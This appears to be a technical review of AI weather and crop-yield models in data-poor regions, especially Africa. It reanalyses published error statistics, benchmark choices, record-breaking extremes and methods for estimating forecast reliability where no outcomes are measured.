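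In 12-hour forecasts, four of the six models had their largest errors in low-income countries, except for one near-tie in which errors were very slightly larger in lower-middle-income countries. By 48 hours, error instead rose with income in every model and for both variables, and the difference kept growing. The table gives the gap in temperature error between the best and worst income groups, in °C.

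| Model | 12 hours | 3 days | 5 days | 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 2.06 |
| Keisler | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 2.06 |
| Pangu-Weather | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 2.00 |
| Spherical CNN | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 2.12 |
| FuXi | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 1.60 |
| NeuralGCM | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 2.07 |

Masi and Balestriero describe this as a growing bias against high-income countries. A simpler explanation is that many low-income countries are in the tropics, where temperature and pressure change little from day to day. The further ahead a forecast looks, the less information it has about the particular day, and its error approaches a limit set by how much the weather varies. If σ is the standard deviation of temperature at a place, a forecast that always gives the average has a root mean square error of σ, and a forecast of realistic weather unrelated to the actual weather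 has an error of √2 · σ. Both limits are lower in the tropics, so one would expect a large gap at ten days even if the forecasts were equally uninformative everywhere.

The gap is small at first and large once the forecasts have lost most of their information, which supports this explanation. FuXi's smaller gap at ten days might also come from smoother forecasts, which would keep its errors closer to σ than to √2 · σ. The study does not divide errors by local variability, so it cannot confirm either point.

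Dividing forecast error by temperature variability can reverse the ranking of two regions. Suppose temperature has a standard deviation of 5 °C in a mid-latitude region and 1.2 °C in a tropical one, and the forecast errors are 2 °C and 1 °C. The tropical forecast has half the error, but its skill over climatology, measured by squared error, is 31% (1 − 1²/1.2²), compared with 84% (1 − 2²/5²) for the mid-latitude forecast. A farmer who already knows the usual temperatures for the time of year therefore learns much less from the tropical forecast.

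Real forecasts show this pattern. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) found that short-range forecasts of unusually high values were generally most skillful outside the tropics and least skillful within them. They think this is probably because tropical weather varies little, which leaves little room to improve on climatology. In *Where Is Weather Predictable and Which Models Get It Right?*, Puthiyaveettil, Beck and Ma (2026) used the correlation between daily forecasts and outcomes, which also does not depend on how much the weather varies. Three days ahead, even the best model for each location predicted temperature and wind in the middle and high latitudes most successfully, and rain in the tropics markedly less well.

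Economists had already found that physical models produce much more accurate forecasts for rich countries than for poor ones. Linsenmeier and Shrader, in *Global inequalities in weather forecasts*, report that temperature forecasts for rich countries are typically better seven days ahead than those for poor countries are one day ahead. Accuracy has improved since 1985, but the gap has remained. In the SAFE results, by contrast, errors after a few days are larger in rich countries. The two findings are compatible if Linsenmeier and Shrader measure accuracy relative to local variability, as their seven-day comparison suggests.

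They attribute the gap partly to weather that is harder to predict and partly to fewer stations and weather balloons, which also report less often, but these causes are difficult to separate. Keane (2025) explains in *Mid-Latitude Versus Tropical Scales of Predictability and Their Implications* that the Earth's rotation has a weaker effect near the equator and the sun's heating a stronger one, while large rotating weather systems dominate outside the tropics. Keane, Parker and colleagues add in a poster, *Demonstrating scales of predictability at tropical and middle latitudes*, that seasonal forecasts are generally better in the tropics even though daily forecasts are worse. Since the tropics have few stations for either kind of forecast, the shortage is unlikely to be the only cause of the gap.

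SAFE can measure little of the effect of missing stations, because a forecast that starts from ERA5 and is tested against ERA5 has zero starting error by definition, however wrong ERA5 may be. A Kenyan team ran GraphCast and compared its forecasts with readings from more than 100 stations across Africa. The errors in temperature and rainfall were about twice those typical of Europe, according to Russo (2026), writing for the Swiss supercomputing centre that hosted the work. The team's leader, Ciira wa Maina, suspects that ERA5 does not always capture local African weather. The European figure is a general benchmark, not a result from the same test, and heavy tropical rain would produce larger errors in millimetres anyway. The doubled temperature error is harder to attribute to climate, because temperature varies less across much of Africa than in Europe.

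The move from physical to AI models may not benefit poor and rich places equally. Ben Bouallègue, Janoušek and Olivetti (2025), in *Does better mean better forecasts for everyone?*, compared the AI model AIFS with the physical model IFS for surface temperature in summer 2025. AIFS had the smaller error at more than half of the grid points. In the northern mid-latitudes it did best over flat land, perhaps because low-lying areas have more stations. Differences linked to GDP were weaker and seemed to follow the general pattern over land. The analysis left out the tropics, where most of the poorest countries are.

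### Rainfall in Africa

Rainfall in Africa is a harder test than temperature because much of it comes from storms smaller than a 25 km grid cell, and few gauges exist to check the forecasts. Nath and colleagues compared GraphCast, GenCast and a newer Google model, the Functional Generative Network (FGN), with ECMWF's physical ensemble between 2020 and 2025. GraphCast gives a single forecast, while GenCast and FGN produce ensembles.

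The researchers had no continental gauge record to use as the truth, so they scored every model against three satellite-based estimates:

- IMERG, from NASA and Japan's space agency, combines microwave and infrared satellite data and adjusts the monthly totals using gauges.
- RFEv2, which the US weather service makes for famine warning, combines similar satellite data with gauge reports that countries share internationally.
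- CHIRPS, from the University of California, Santa Barbara, estimates rain from how long cold cloud stays overhead, scales this to a map of average rainfall and then adds station data.

All three use gauges, so they are less reliable where gauges are few. They may also share errors in those places, so agreement between them is only limited evidence that they are accurate.

In areas that average at least 1 mm of rain a day in the month concerned, the AI models beat the physical ensemble on all three datasets. Their advantage was about twice as large on IMERG as on the other two. From June to September, the main rainy season in West Africa, the physical ensemble stopped beating climatology at lead times of five to seven days. The AI models generally beat it further ahead, although on RFEv2 and CHIRPS they too had stopped doing so by about day seven.

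The main result is a median gain of about 5% over the physical model for both GraphCast and FGN, counting only the grid cells where the difference between the models was statistically significant. Measured against IMERG, more than half of the cells met this condition in most seasons and at most lead times, but against CHIRPS only about a quarter or less did. Cells with small differences rarely pass a significance test, so the median gain across all of Africa is probably below 5%.

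The maps show large regional differences. The gain exceeded 15% one day ahead around Cameroon and Gabon between June and September, but fell quickly to 2–5% at longer lead times. It was 7–10% in eastern and southern Africa during their rainy seasons, and only 3–5% in the Congo Basin at every lead time. Nath and colleagues suggest that sparse observations there may limit any model, because every forecast starts from a poor estimate of the state of the atmosphere.

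The AI models' advantage shrinks with altitude. In wet areas above 2,000 metres, the AI and physical models show no meaningful difference when checked against IMERG, and the physical model is slightly ahead against RFEv2 for forecasts of less than a week. In dry areas at these altitudes, the physical model does better when checked against either RFEv2 or CHIRPS. Its grid spacing has been about 9 km since 2023, compared with 25 km for the AI models, so it represents mountains and the dry, sinking air around them in more detail.

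The most troubling result is that, measured against CHIRPS, every model except GraphCast did worse than climatology over all areas combined. The poor scores come from the dry areas and may be due more to CHIRPS than to the forecasts. CHIRPS multiplies its satellite estimate by the long-term average, so it always records zero rain where that average is zero. GraphCast forecasts no rain at all more often, while an ensemble often includes some members with a little rain. GraphCast may therefore score well because its forecasts match a quirk of the dataset. Weather models are also known to produce too much drizzle, which would lower their scores in deserts even against perfect measurements. Only rain gauges in the dry areas could distinguish between these explanations.

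Nath and colleagues recalibrated the forecasts before computing any of these scores. They used past pairs of forecasts and rainfall estimates to convert each model's output into probabilities, then scored the result on years they had left out. They fitted the correction separately for each model, lead time, dataset and climate zone. Recalibration makes the comparison fair, since GraphCast gives no probabilities of its own, but it means the scores measure what a weather service could achieve with a suitable correction, not the quality of the raw forecast. The correction can also be inaccurate where rainfall changes sharply over short distances, as in the Ethiopian Highlands, because it pools all the cells of a climate zone.

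Google.org funded the study, which compares three Google models with a competitor, although Nath and colleagues state that Google.org had no role in the design or analysis. Independent evidence is consistent with the study's findings. Puthiyaveettil and colleagues found that AIFS was the best of four freely available models for daily rain at every lead time from one to ten days. Its three-day forecasts for the tropics explained more than three times as much of the variance as those of GEFS, an American physical model. But its rainfall forecasts became too uniform at longer lead times, which is a problem for anyone who needs warning of a heavy storm.

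### Heat, cold and wind beyond the record

An AI model learns from past weather, so record-breaking weather is a hard test for it. *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026), a Carbon Brief article, describes a 2026 study in *Science Advances* by Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues. The researchers looked for values in 2018 and 2020 that broke records set between 1979 and 2017. For 2020 alone, ERA5 contained about 160,000 heat records, 33,000 cold records and 53,000 wind records. The team compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physical forecast.

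Two of the three AI models were more accurate than HRES across all weather in 2020, but HRES had smaller errors than all three for record-breaking weather. The AI models forecast temperatures that were too low during record heat and too high during record cold, and they did worse when the old record was broken by a wider margin.

Statisticians object that a test limited to days when a record fell rewards exaggeration, a problem they call the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose the chance of a record 45 °C is 10% and the chance of 38 °C is 90%. A model trained to minimise squared error will forecast the mean, 38.7 °C. If a second forecaster adds 3 °C to every forecast, the error on record days falls from 6.3 °C to 3.3 °C. On all other days it rises from 0.7 °C to 3.7 °C, but the test excludes those days.

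Biegert and colleagues avoided the problem by including every day and scoring only the part of the forecast that concerns extremes. They recalibrated each model and then used a version of CRPS that starts at a threshold t, such as the old record:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ₜ^∞ [F(z) − 1(z ≥ y)]² dz

A forecast now loses points for giving too little probability to a record that happens or too much to one that does not. GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records in 2020 for every variable, type of record and lead time, with about 20 million pairs of forecasts and outcomes for each variable and lead time. These scores are a best case, because the recalibration used the same year's data as the test.

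In a separate analysis of 2022 that they summarise, the AI models forecast record-breaking events less often than HRES, so their errors were mostly misses, while HRES's were mostly false alarms. The differences in ranking came mainly from miscalibration rather than discrimination. A weather service with a long series of local observations could correct the miscalibration, for example by learning that when a given model forecasts 41 °C, the temperature often reaches 44 °C. For a service without such observations, Zhang and colleagues' result may be the better guide, whatever its statistical flaws.

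Ensembles give probabilities without a separate correction. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested the operational versions of GenCast and FGN against ECMWF's physical ensemble. They compared forecasts of surface temperature over land in 2022, up to five days ahead, and counted a record when the temperature exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum in ERA5 for that grid cell, month and hour.

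FGN's probabilities for record heat three days ahead were 24% more accurate than the physical ensemble's, and GenCast's were 21% more accurate, measured by the Brier score (the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome). Depending on lead time, 39–45% of records were hotter than every member of the physical ensemble, compared with 9–17% for FGN and 11–21% for GenCast. The AI models were also better calibrated. There were 148 records for every 100 that the physical ensemble's probabilities implied, compared with about 97 for FGN and 95 for GenCast.

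Those calibration figures pool all land, so they could hide failures in particular regions. Both AI models beat the physical ensemble at forecasting record heat on every continent, but the gains were among the smallest in Africa. A standard statistical correction of the physical ensemble, fitted to two years of past forecasts, improved its forecasts of records by 14% worldwide but by only 2–3% in Africa. For temperature in general, both AI models did worse than the physical ensemble in part of Central Africa.

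The Central African result is hard to interpret because Wessel and colleagues scored all the models against ECMWF's operational analysis, which comes from the same physical model as the ensemble. Where there are few observations, that analysis stays close to the physical model's first guess, which may give the physical ensemble an advantage. The AI models may be worse in Central Africa, or they may only agree less with ECMWF's analysis.

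The choice of reference dataset matters even more for records than for ordinary weather. In 2022, ERA5 contained 622,799 cases of record heat and ECMWF's analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. About half of the records in ERA5 were therefore missing from ECMWF's analysis. The ranking of the models also depended on the dataset used. Against ERA5, the physical ensemble beat both operational AI models on the probability of records in forecasts three days ahead. An earlier version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, beat the physical ensemble when scored against ERA5 but came last when scored against ECMWF's analysis.

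Wessel and colleagues also tested the forecasts against observations from 5,778 weather stations. The AI models again gave better probabilities for records, by 7–19% at lead times of 72 and 84 hours. But about half of the station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, far more than in the test against the analysis, and 62–63% were hotter than every member of the physical ensemble. Part of the increase must come from comparing a point with a grid cell. The test also included only stations with observations from at least 20 different years for the month and hour in question. Many African stations probably don't meet that requirement, so the most trustworthy evidence is likely to be scarcest where the forecasts most need checking.

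AI forecasts of record rainfall remain largely untested. The *Science Advances* study left out record rainfall, as Kyle Hilburn of Colorado State University points out in Tandon's article. Wessel and colleagues examined only temperature, which varies smoothly enough to provide large samples, and Nath and colleagues did not score extreme rain separately. The best direct evidence from a region where floods are common is the comparison with rain gauges in India, in which all three AI models forecast too few days of heavy rain.

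## Crop yield forecasts in countries the model has not seen

Crop models have data on growing conditions nearly everywhere but few measurements of yield. A maize field gives only one or two harvests a year, and somebody has to weigh them, whereas river gauges and weather stations can record an outcome every day.

### From satellite images to a yield estimate

Healthy leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared light. Analysts combine the two in the normalised difference vegetation index (NDVI), the usual satellite measure of greenness:

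NDVI = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

A field that reflects 50% of near-infrared light and 8% of red light has an NDVI of 0.72. Bare soil that reflects 30% of near-infrared and 20% of red has an NDVI of 0.20. The index responds to leaves, not grain, and it levels off under a dense canopy, so a good field and a very good one can have about the same NDVI.

Kallenberg, Paudel and colleagues (2026), in *CY-Bench*, describe how such images become inputs for a forecast. CY-Bench is an open dataset for forecasting maize and wheat yields by district or province. Its developers keep only the pixels where a crop map shows the right crop, then average greenness, weather and soil moisture over each district. They align the dates with the local growing season and discard everything after the day on which the forecast is due. For simpler models they summarise the rest as monthly averages,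 running totals of greenness and warmth, and counts of dry days and days above 35 °C. A regression then relates these numbers to reported yields. In its simplest form it might be:

yield = a + b₁ · greenness + b₂ · rainfall + b₃ · hot days

The values of a and b can only come from places with harvest records. The inputs already cover the world, so Kallenberg and colleagues need only yield statistics to add another country.

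CY-Bench takes its weather data from ERA5, which has errors where weather stations are few. It uses the same crop map every year, and much of Africa lacks the ground data needed to check that map. *How accurate are existing land cover maps for agriculture in Sub-Saharan Africa?* provides reference points for Kenya, Malawi, Mali, Rwanda, Tanzania and other countries. CY-Bench also has no data on fertiliser, seed variety, pests or irrigation, which can make yields differ between fields that get the same rain.

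Measurements from individual fields are scarcer than district statistics and unevenly spread. *Maize management and yield of smallholder farmers in Sub-Saharan Africa*, a dataset from the charity One Acre Fund, covers 7,367 fields in eastern Uganda and western Kenya but only 115 in north-central Nigeria. It includes only fields planted with maize alone, although many African smallholders mix crops. Surveyors often measure yield with a crop cut, which requires visiting the field at harvest time to cut and weigh the crop from a small plot.

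### A test in five African countries

Adjei (2026), in *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?*, tested whether a model can do without local harvest records. He used 6,404 maize yields from Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, Rwanda and Tanzania between 2017 and 2022, and compared three ways of describing each field:

- Spectral features: the field's brightness in ten bands of light measured by the Sentinel-2 satellites, four indices such as NDVI, and three rainfall statistics from CHIRPS.
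- Prithvi features: 768 numbers from Prithvi-EO-1.0, a model that NASA and IBM trained on satellite images by hiding parts of each image and making the model fill them in.
- ViT features: 768 numbers from ViT-Base, a model trained on ordinary photographs.

He paired each description with three regression methods. Ridge regression fits a weighted sum and penalises large weights. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. XGBoost adds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

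Adjei tested all nine combinations twice. In the first test he divided the fields at random into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. In the second he withheld one country at a time. The score is R-squared, which measures skill in squared error over a forecast that always gives the average yield of the test fields:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average yield)

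| Features | Regression method | R², random split | R², country withheld | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral | Ridge | 0.191 | −0.093 | 0.284 |
| Spectral | Random forest | 0.289 | −0.073 | 0.362 |
| Spectral | XGBoost | 0.291 | −0.068 | 0.359 |
| Prithvi | Ridge | 0.180 | −0.027 | 0.207 |
| Prithvi | Random forest | 0.294 | −0.068 | 0.362 |
| Prithvi | XGBoost | 0.300 | −0.060 | 0.360 |
| ViT | Ridge | 0.169 | −0.036 | 0.205 |
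| ViT | Random forest | 0.211 | −0.042 | 0.253 |
| ViT | XGBoost | 0.219 | −0.040 | 0.259 |

Every score is negative when the country is withheld. The gaps run from 0.205 to 0.362. Adjei's text gives 0.216 to 0.384, but both figures come from subtraction errors, because 0.180 − (−0.027) is 0.207 and 0.191 − (−0.093) is 0.284. His conclusion doesn't depend on these figures.

Adjei calls the random-split scores "within-country" performance, but much of that performance may come from telling the five countries apart. Differences between the countries' average yields account for about 27% of the variance in the whole sample, so predicting each field's yield as its country's average would score about 0.27, close to the best model's 0.30. The models were not given country names, but they could have inferred roughly where a field was from rainfall and reflected light.

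R² slightly understates how well the models did in the withheld countries. It compares a model with the true average yield of the test fields, which nobody knows in a country without records. The average of the other four countries is a more realistic reference. Pooling Adjei's results gives a typical error of about 1,946 kg per hectare for that reference, compared with 1,850–1,908 for the models. The images and rainfall data therefore reduced the error by 2–5%, a real but very small gain.

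The test has several limits, most of which Adjei states himself. He kept Prithvi frozen, without further training on African maize. Prithvi is also designed for a series of images through the season, but he gave it one composite per season, so the input did not show when a crop turned green or dried out. Its original training images came mostly from North America, where fields are far larger. The result applies to frozen features from a single composite and does not show how well a fully adapted model could do.

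Adjei had almost no field measurements with known locations in Nigeria, so he used official statistics there instead and took the satellite image at the centre of each administrative unit. The collection he used lists Nigerian yields by state, so an image of a small patch of land may be paired with a whole state's average yield. When he dropped Nigeria and repeated the test with spectral features, the scores fell further, to between −0.14 and −0.28, so poor Nigerian data alone cannot explain the failure.

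Adjei also trained the models on the logarithm of yield and converted the forecasts back to yields. An average of logarithms converts to a value below the ordinary average, so the forecasts will tend to be too low unless he corrected for this, and he mentions no correction. This would lower the scores in both tests.

### The Rwandan case

Rwandan fields in the sample averaged 3,993 kg per hectare, with a standard deviation of 1,874. The other four countries averaged about 2,505. Suppose a forecaster gives 2,505 for every Rwandan field. The mean squared error is the variance of Rwandan yields plus the square of the gap between the two averages, so:

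R² = 1 − (1,874² + 1,488²) / 1,874² = −(1,488 / 1,874)² ≈ −0.63

The variance cancels, so R² depends only on the distance between the forecast level and the country's average yield, relative to the spread of its yields. Repeating this calculation for each country reproduces Adjei's baseline scores.

| Withheld country | Average yield (kg/ha) | Average of the other four | R² of forecasting that average |
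|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 3,278 | 2,627 | −0.17 |
| Malawi | 1,918 | 3,041 | −0.68 |
| Nigeria | 1,256 | 3,034 | −2.12 |
| Rwanda | 3,993 | 2,505 | −0.63 |
| Tanzania | 3,255 | 2,638 | −0.14 |

The forecast is 37% too low for Rwanda and 59% too high for Malawi. Overestimates are more dangerous than underestimates for programs that pay out when harvests fail, such as Malawi's drought insurance.

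Better image features would not necessarily remove this kind of error. If new features explained 30% of the variance among Rwandan fields but left the overall level at 2,505, R² would be 0.30 − 0.63, or −0.33. The features would have to explain 63% of the variance to bring R² to zero, and Adjei's best model explained 30% even when trained on data from every country.

The features would also have to reflect the cause of Rwanda's higher yields, and they may not if that cause is more fertiliser or a different seed variety. A model trained on four countries has data from thousands of fields but only four national yield levels, which is too few to identify what determines those levels.

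Adjei goes further and concludes that no image features, however rich, could accurately predict yields for a country whose yields lie in a different range. His evidence is that the countries with the most unusual yields, Nigeria and Rwanda, were the hardest to predict. But any forecast that stays near the average of the other countries will have the largest errors where yields are most unusual, so the pattern would appear whatever the cause. An image that showed why yields were high would solve the problem. The best models also had smaller errors than the baseline in every country, including Rwanda, so the features already contain some useful information.

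### Two summaries of the same errors

The R² scores of −0.03 to −0.09 come from pooling all the fields. Adjei also calculated R² separately for each country and averaged the five results, which gave −0.47 to −0.63 for the same forecasts.

Pooled R² and the average of the countries' R² values differ mostly because they compare errors with different spreads. Pooled R² uses the spread of the whole sample, a standard deviation of 1,825 kg per hectare that includes the large differences between countries. The typical spread within countries is about 1,563 kg per hectare, and against that smaller spread the same errors give an R² of −0.40 to −0.49. The rest of the difference arises because the average gives each country equal weight and is sensitive to the worst one.

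The pooled score therefore understates how badly the forecasts do within a typical country. By that score, the model is nearly as good as predicting the average, but a local official who knew the national average would usually do much better. The average over countries also doesn't show how much the results vary. The standard deviation between countries was 0.32 to 0.70, larger than any difference between the feature sets, so Adjei treats the ranking of the nine combinations as indicative only.

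Neither summary shows whether a model ranks fields correctly within a country. A forecast can be far too low everywhere in Rwanda and still identify the districts with lower yields, which would be useful to an agency deciding where to send help first.

### Countries that do have records

CY-Bench covers 38 countries for maize and 29 for wheat. It includes 13 African countries but has no maize data for Tanzania or Uganda and no wheat data for Canada, Russia or Ukraine. Its standard test withholds one year at a time.

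*Benchmarking the State of AI for Crop Yield Forecasting* (Kallenberg, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) used the dataset for the broadest comparison of methods so far. The researchers trained each model separately in every country and forecast five later years in turn. Because these models had each country's own records to learn from, their accuracy is a rough upper limit for forecasts in countries without records.

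The best AI model beat the best traditional method in 26 of 36 countries for maize and 21 of 27 for wheat. The median reduction in error was 8.8% for maize and 11.9% for wheat. In a country where the typical error is 25% of the average yield, an 8.8% reduction brings it to about 23%. These figures may slightly overstate the gains, because the comparison takes the lowest error among 16 AI models but only three traditional methods, and the best of a larger group is more likely to have done well by chance.

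The same researchers also measured separately how well the forecasts distinguished good districts from bad ones and good years from bad ones. Across districts in the same year, forecasts from TabICL, the best AI model for maize by this measure, had a median correlation of 0.73 with reported yields. A simple extrapolation of each district's past trend scored almost as well, at 0.71, because productive districts tend to stay productive.

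Forecasting departures from a district's usual yield was much harder. The highest median correlation among the main models was 0.16 for maize, from a random forest, and 0.18 for wheat, from LPJmL, a conventional simulation of plant growth. A correlation of 0.18 explains about 3% of the variance. These forecasts used data from the whole growing season, so they had more information than any early warning would. Famine warnings depend mainly on recognising an unusually bad year, and the models are weak at this even where they have years of local yields.

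Neither CY-Bench study withheld a country from training to test a model on it. The dataset would allow this, and a test on 36 maize countries would show far more than a test on five, including which kinds of countries a model can be transferred between.

### Where transfer has worked

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Climate-Aware Crop Yield Prediction with Earth Observation Data*, Chakravarty (2025) tested two models on US farming regions withheld from training. R² was often negative there too, although one statistics agency covers the whole country. But one of the models reached an R² of about 0.45 for maize in the Northern Great Plains.

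Chakravarty also trained a model on one region at a time and tested it on the others. A model trained in the Eastern Uplands forecast the 2022 maize yield in the Northern Crescent with an error of about 1.4 tonnes per hectare. A model trained on the Northern Crescent's earlier years had an error of 1.5, so data from the other region worked as well as local data. In the Prairie Gateway, the Eastern Uplands model had an error of 6.1 tonnes per hectare, against 2.7 for the local model. He attributes the difficulty of forecasting yields in the Prairie Gateway partly to its semi-arid climate and to irrigation that the models had no data on. Without local yield data, a user could not have been sure whether to expect the small error or the large one.

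Models transfer more reliably when the new country supplies some data. *SustainBench* (2021) cites a soybean model trained in Argentina and then adapted to Brazil. Its error was 0.38 tonnes per hectare, compared with 0.42 for a model trained only on Brazilian data. *FARM* (2025) shows that a later version of Prithvi can predict differences in canola yield within fields after further training on yield maps, the step Adjei left out. Both models used local harvest data, so the results show that a global model can make a small local record more useful, but they do not test forecasts in countries the model has not seen.

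Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model*, found another cause of failure that may be easier to fix. They tested a version of Prithvi trained on about 5,000 American images to identify crops, not to estimate yields. Its average accuracy fell from 65% in the United States to 40% in Europe. Much of the decline came from images taken at the wrong stage of the local growing season. Matching image dates to a local crop calendar requires no harvest measurements, but it would not correct a wrong yield level. They also cite a 2026 study in which features from AlphaEarth, another satellite model, explained about 80% of the variance in American maize and soybean yields but failed in Argentina.

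### Missing tests of uncertainty

All of these studies evaluate a single predicted yield for each place. None reports how often the actual yield in a country left out of training fell inside a forecast interval, so they provide no evidence on calibration.

A developer could add intervals to the forecasts by conformal prediction, which sets their width from a model's errors on data kept out of training. If 90% of those errors are below 800 kg per hectare, the 90% interval is the forecast plus or minus 800 kg. The method guarantees the stated coverage on average, but only if new cases come from the same distribution as the data used to set the width. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that the method does not control what happens when a model extrapolates beyond those data.

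In Adjei's figures, yields in the four countries other than Rwanda have a standard deviation of about 1,704 kg per hectare. If their distribution is roughly bell-shaped, an interval from 322 to 4,688 kg contains 80% of them. If Rwandan yields are also roughly bell-shaped, the same interval would contain only about 62% of them, and nearly all the rest would be above it. A real model would have narrower intervals, so the same error in the average yield could leave more yields outside them.

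A model's confidence may not reveal when its predictions are unreliable. When Kolluru and colleagues gave the crop-identification model images from the wrong part of the season, its accuracy fell sharply but its confidence stayed high. It confidently mislabelled between 12% and 51% of each affected scene.

### How reliable the yield records are

Developers train and test yield models on official statistics, which are often estimates themselves. *HarvestStat Africa* (Lee, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) compiles district and provincial records for 33 African countries. CY-Bench takes nearly all its African yields from this collection, and Adjei took his Nigerian yields from it. Lee and colleagues note that about 30% of the entries in FAOSTAT, the UN's global crop database, are flagged as estimated, imputed or unofficial.

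Lee and colleagues' production totals for grain have a median correlation of 0.82 with FAOSTAT's. This suggests that copying and processing errors are limited, but both collections rely heavily on government figures, so they can share the same mistakes. Some statistics offices reuse an earlier year's figure when they cannot collect a new one, as happened for Ethiopia's Tigray region in 2021/22 after war broke out. Lee and colleagues flag runs of at least four values that repeat or follow a trend almost exactly, since real harvests rarely do. District boundaries also change. Ethiopia's boundary changes required up to six adjustments in 25 years, each relying on assumptions about how to divide old harvests among new districts.

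Detailed-looking global maps of past yields can hide these gaps. Lee and colleagues compared their records with two such maps, which use national totals to fill in missing district data. In many African countries, the maps showed yields in every district rising and falling by the same amount from year to year. A model trained on these maps could learn little about local droughts.

The most serious bias is that the worst harvests can be missing from both the training data and the test data. In some countries, surveyors save time and fuel by not visiting areas where crops have failed, so the record shows a missing value instead of a yield near zero. CY-Bench then removes any remaining zeros as a basic check against reporting errors.

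Suppose ten districts of equal size suffer a drought. Six harvest 1.2 tonnes per hectare and four harvest 0.1. The true average is 0.76 tonnes, but if nobody surveys the four failed districts, the recorded average is 1.2. A model that forecasts 1.2 tonnes for all ten would get a perfect score against the recorded yields. Yet its forecast overestimates the region's harvest by 58% and does not identify the four districts that most need food.

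## Estimating reliability where forecasts cannot be checked

An analyst judging the reliability of a forecast for an unmeasured river has no local outcomes to compare it with. The analyst can still examine the inputs for that river, which satellites and weather models supply nearly everywhere, and the model's errors at rivers with gauges. Every method of estimating reliability in such places relies on one or both of these, and on some assumption about how errors at measured places relate to errors at unmeasured ones.

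### Predicting skill from catchment attributes

One approach is to train a second model to predict the first model's score. Nearing and colleagues used their flood model's F1 scores at withheld gauges to train a random forest to predict, from a catchment's attributes, whether its score would be above or below the average. The random forest was right for 73% of gauges and a similar classifier for GloFAS was right for 71%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

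The most useful attributes for predicting the AI model's score were drainage area, elevation and two measures of evaporation, which indicate how dry a catchment is. The model generally did better in small basins and in humid ones. No single attribute was strongly correlated with the score, so a simple rule such as "distrust large dry basins" would leave out much of what the classifier had learned.

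Part of the 27% error is probably noise in the scores themselves. A complete record from 1984 to 2021 contains about 19 two-year floods. If a model predicts 40% of them, the standard error of that figure is about 11 percentage points, so chance alone puts some gauges on the wrong side of the average.

A user may care more about which of two forecasts to follow than about whether a forecast is above average. Nearing and colleagues trained another classifier to pick the better model at each gauge, and it largely failed. It usually chose the AI model, including at 70% of the gauges where GloFAS was better. A weather service therefore can't use these attributes to decide where to keep the older system.

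The researchers also trained a version that predicts the F1 score itself for two-year floods, and mapped its predictions for 1.03 million catchments. Even if unmeasured catchments were just like measured ones, a map with the classifier's error rate would put about 280,000 catchments in the wrong half.

Gauged and ungauged rivers may well differ. Suppose the second model's only information about a catchment is whether it is dry. Suppose also that the flood model scores 0.4 on dry-country rivers that flow all year and 0.1 on those that don't. If 90% of the gauged dry-country rivers flow all year, their average score is 0.37, and the map will show 0.37 for every dry catchment. If only 20% of the ungauged ones flow all year, their true average is 0.16. Testing the map on more gauged rivers would not expose the error, because dry-country rivers with gauges do average 0.37.

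The map is also optimistic for two other reasons. A random forest predicts by averaging scores from its training data, so it can never rate a catchment below the worst gauge in that data. The scores also came from the random split, which is an easier test than forecasting a river with no gauges nearby. A harder test would train the skill predictor on five continents and check it on the sixth, but the study does not report one. The map is reasonable evidence about an unmeasured tributary in a well-gauged region. For a river in a country that shares no data, it mostly shows how the model performs on gauged rivers with similar attributes elsewhere.

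### Distance from the training data

A second method measures how much a place differs from the training data, rather than predicting a score. Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, define an "area of applicability" where a model's cross-validation error should hold on average. Cross-validation divides the data into groups, or folds, and predicts each from a model trained on the others. Their method needs only the training data, the trained model and the inputs for the new place.

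The analyst first puts every input on a common scale by dividing it by its standard deviation, s, and then multiplies it by its importance to the model, w. One measure of importance is how much the error grows when the values of that input are shuffled. The distance between two places, a and b, is then:

d(a, b) = √( Σⱼ [wⱼ · (aⱼ − bⱼ) / sⱼ]² )

The dissimilarity index of a new place k is its distance to the nearest training point, divided by the average distance between all pairs of training points:

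DI(k) = min d(k, i) / d̄

An index of 0 means that some training point has identical inputs. An index above 1 means that the nearest training point is further away than training points typically are from each other.

Suppose rainfall has an importance of 3 in a model and slope an importance of 1, and the average distance between training points is 5. A new catchment differs from its nearest match by two standard deviations of rainfall and one of slope. Its distance is √(6² + 1²), or 6.1, which is divided by the average distance to give an index of 1.2. Another catchment differs by 0.2 standard deviations of rainfall and two of slope. Its index is only 0.4, because slope has little weight in the model.

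To set the threshold, the analyst computes the same index for each training point using only points from other folds, which measures how unfamiliar the test cases were during cross-validation. The threshold is the largest of these values after removing outliers, those more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the 75th percentile. A place with a higher index is outside the area of applicability. The preprint (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020) used the 95th percentile instead, so maps from the two versions can differ slightly. In the same worked case, the threshold was 0.59 under the preprint's rule and 0.64 under the later one.

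Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 artificial mapping tasks in Europe, in which they knew the true value everywhere. The true error matched the cross-validation error on average inside the area of applicability, but was much larger outside it. In the case they describe in detail, the cross-validation error was 0.08, and the true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside.

The index separates familiar places from unfamiliar ones better than it ranks the familiar places within the area. When used to predict the size of the error there, it explained on average only 21% of the variation.

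The tests also favored the method because the true values were a fixed function of six climate variables, and the model had all six. Real outcomes also depend on things the model has no data on. The index can detect unfamiliar inputs, but not a change in how inputs relate to outcomes.

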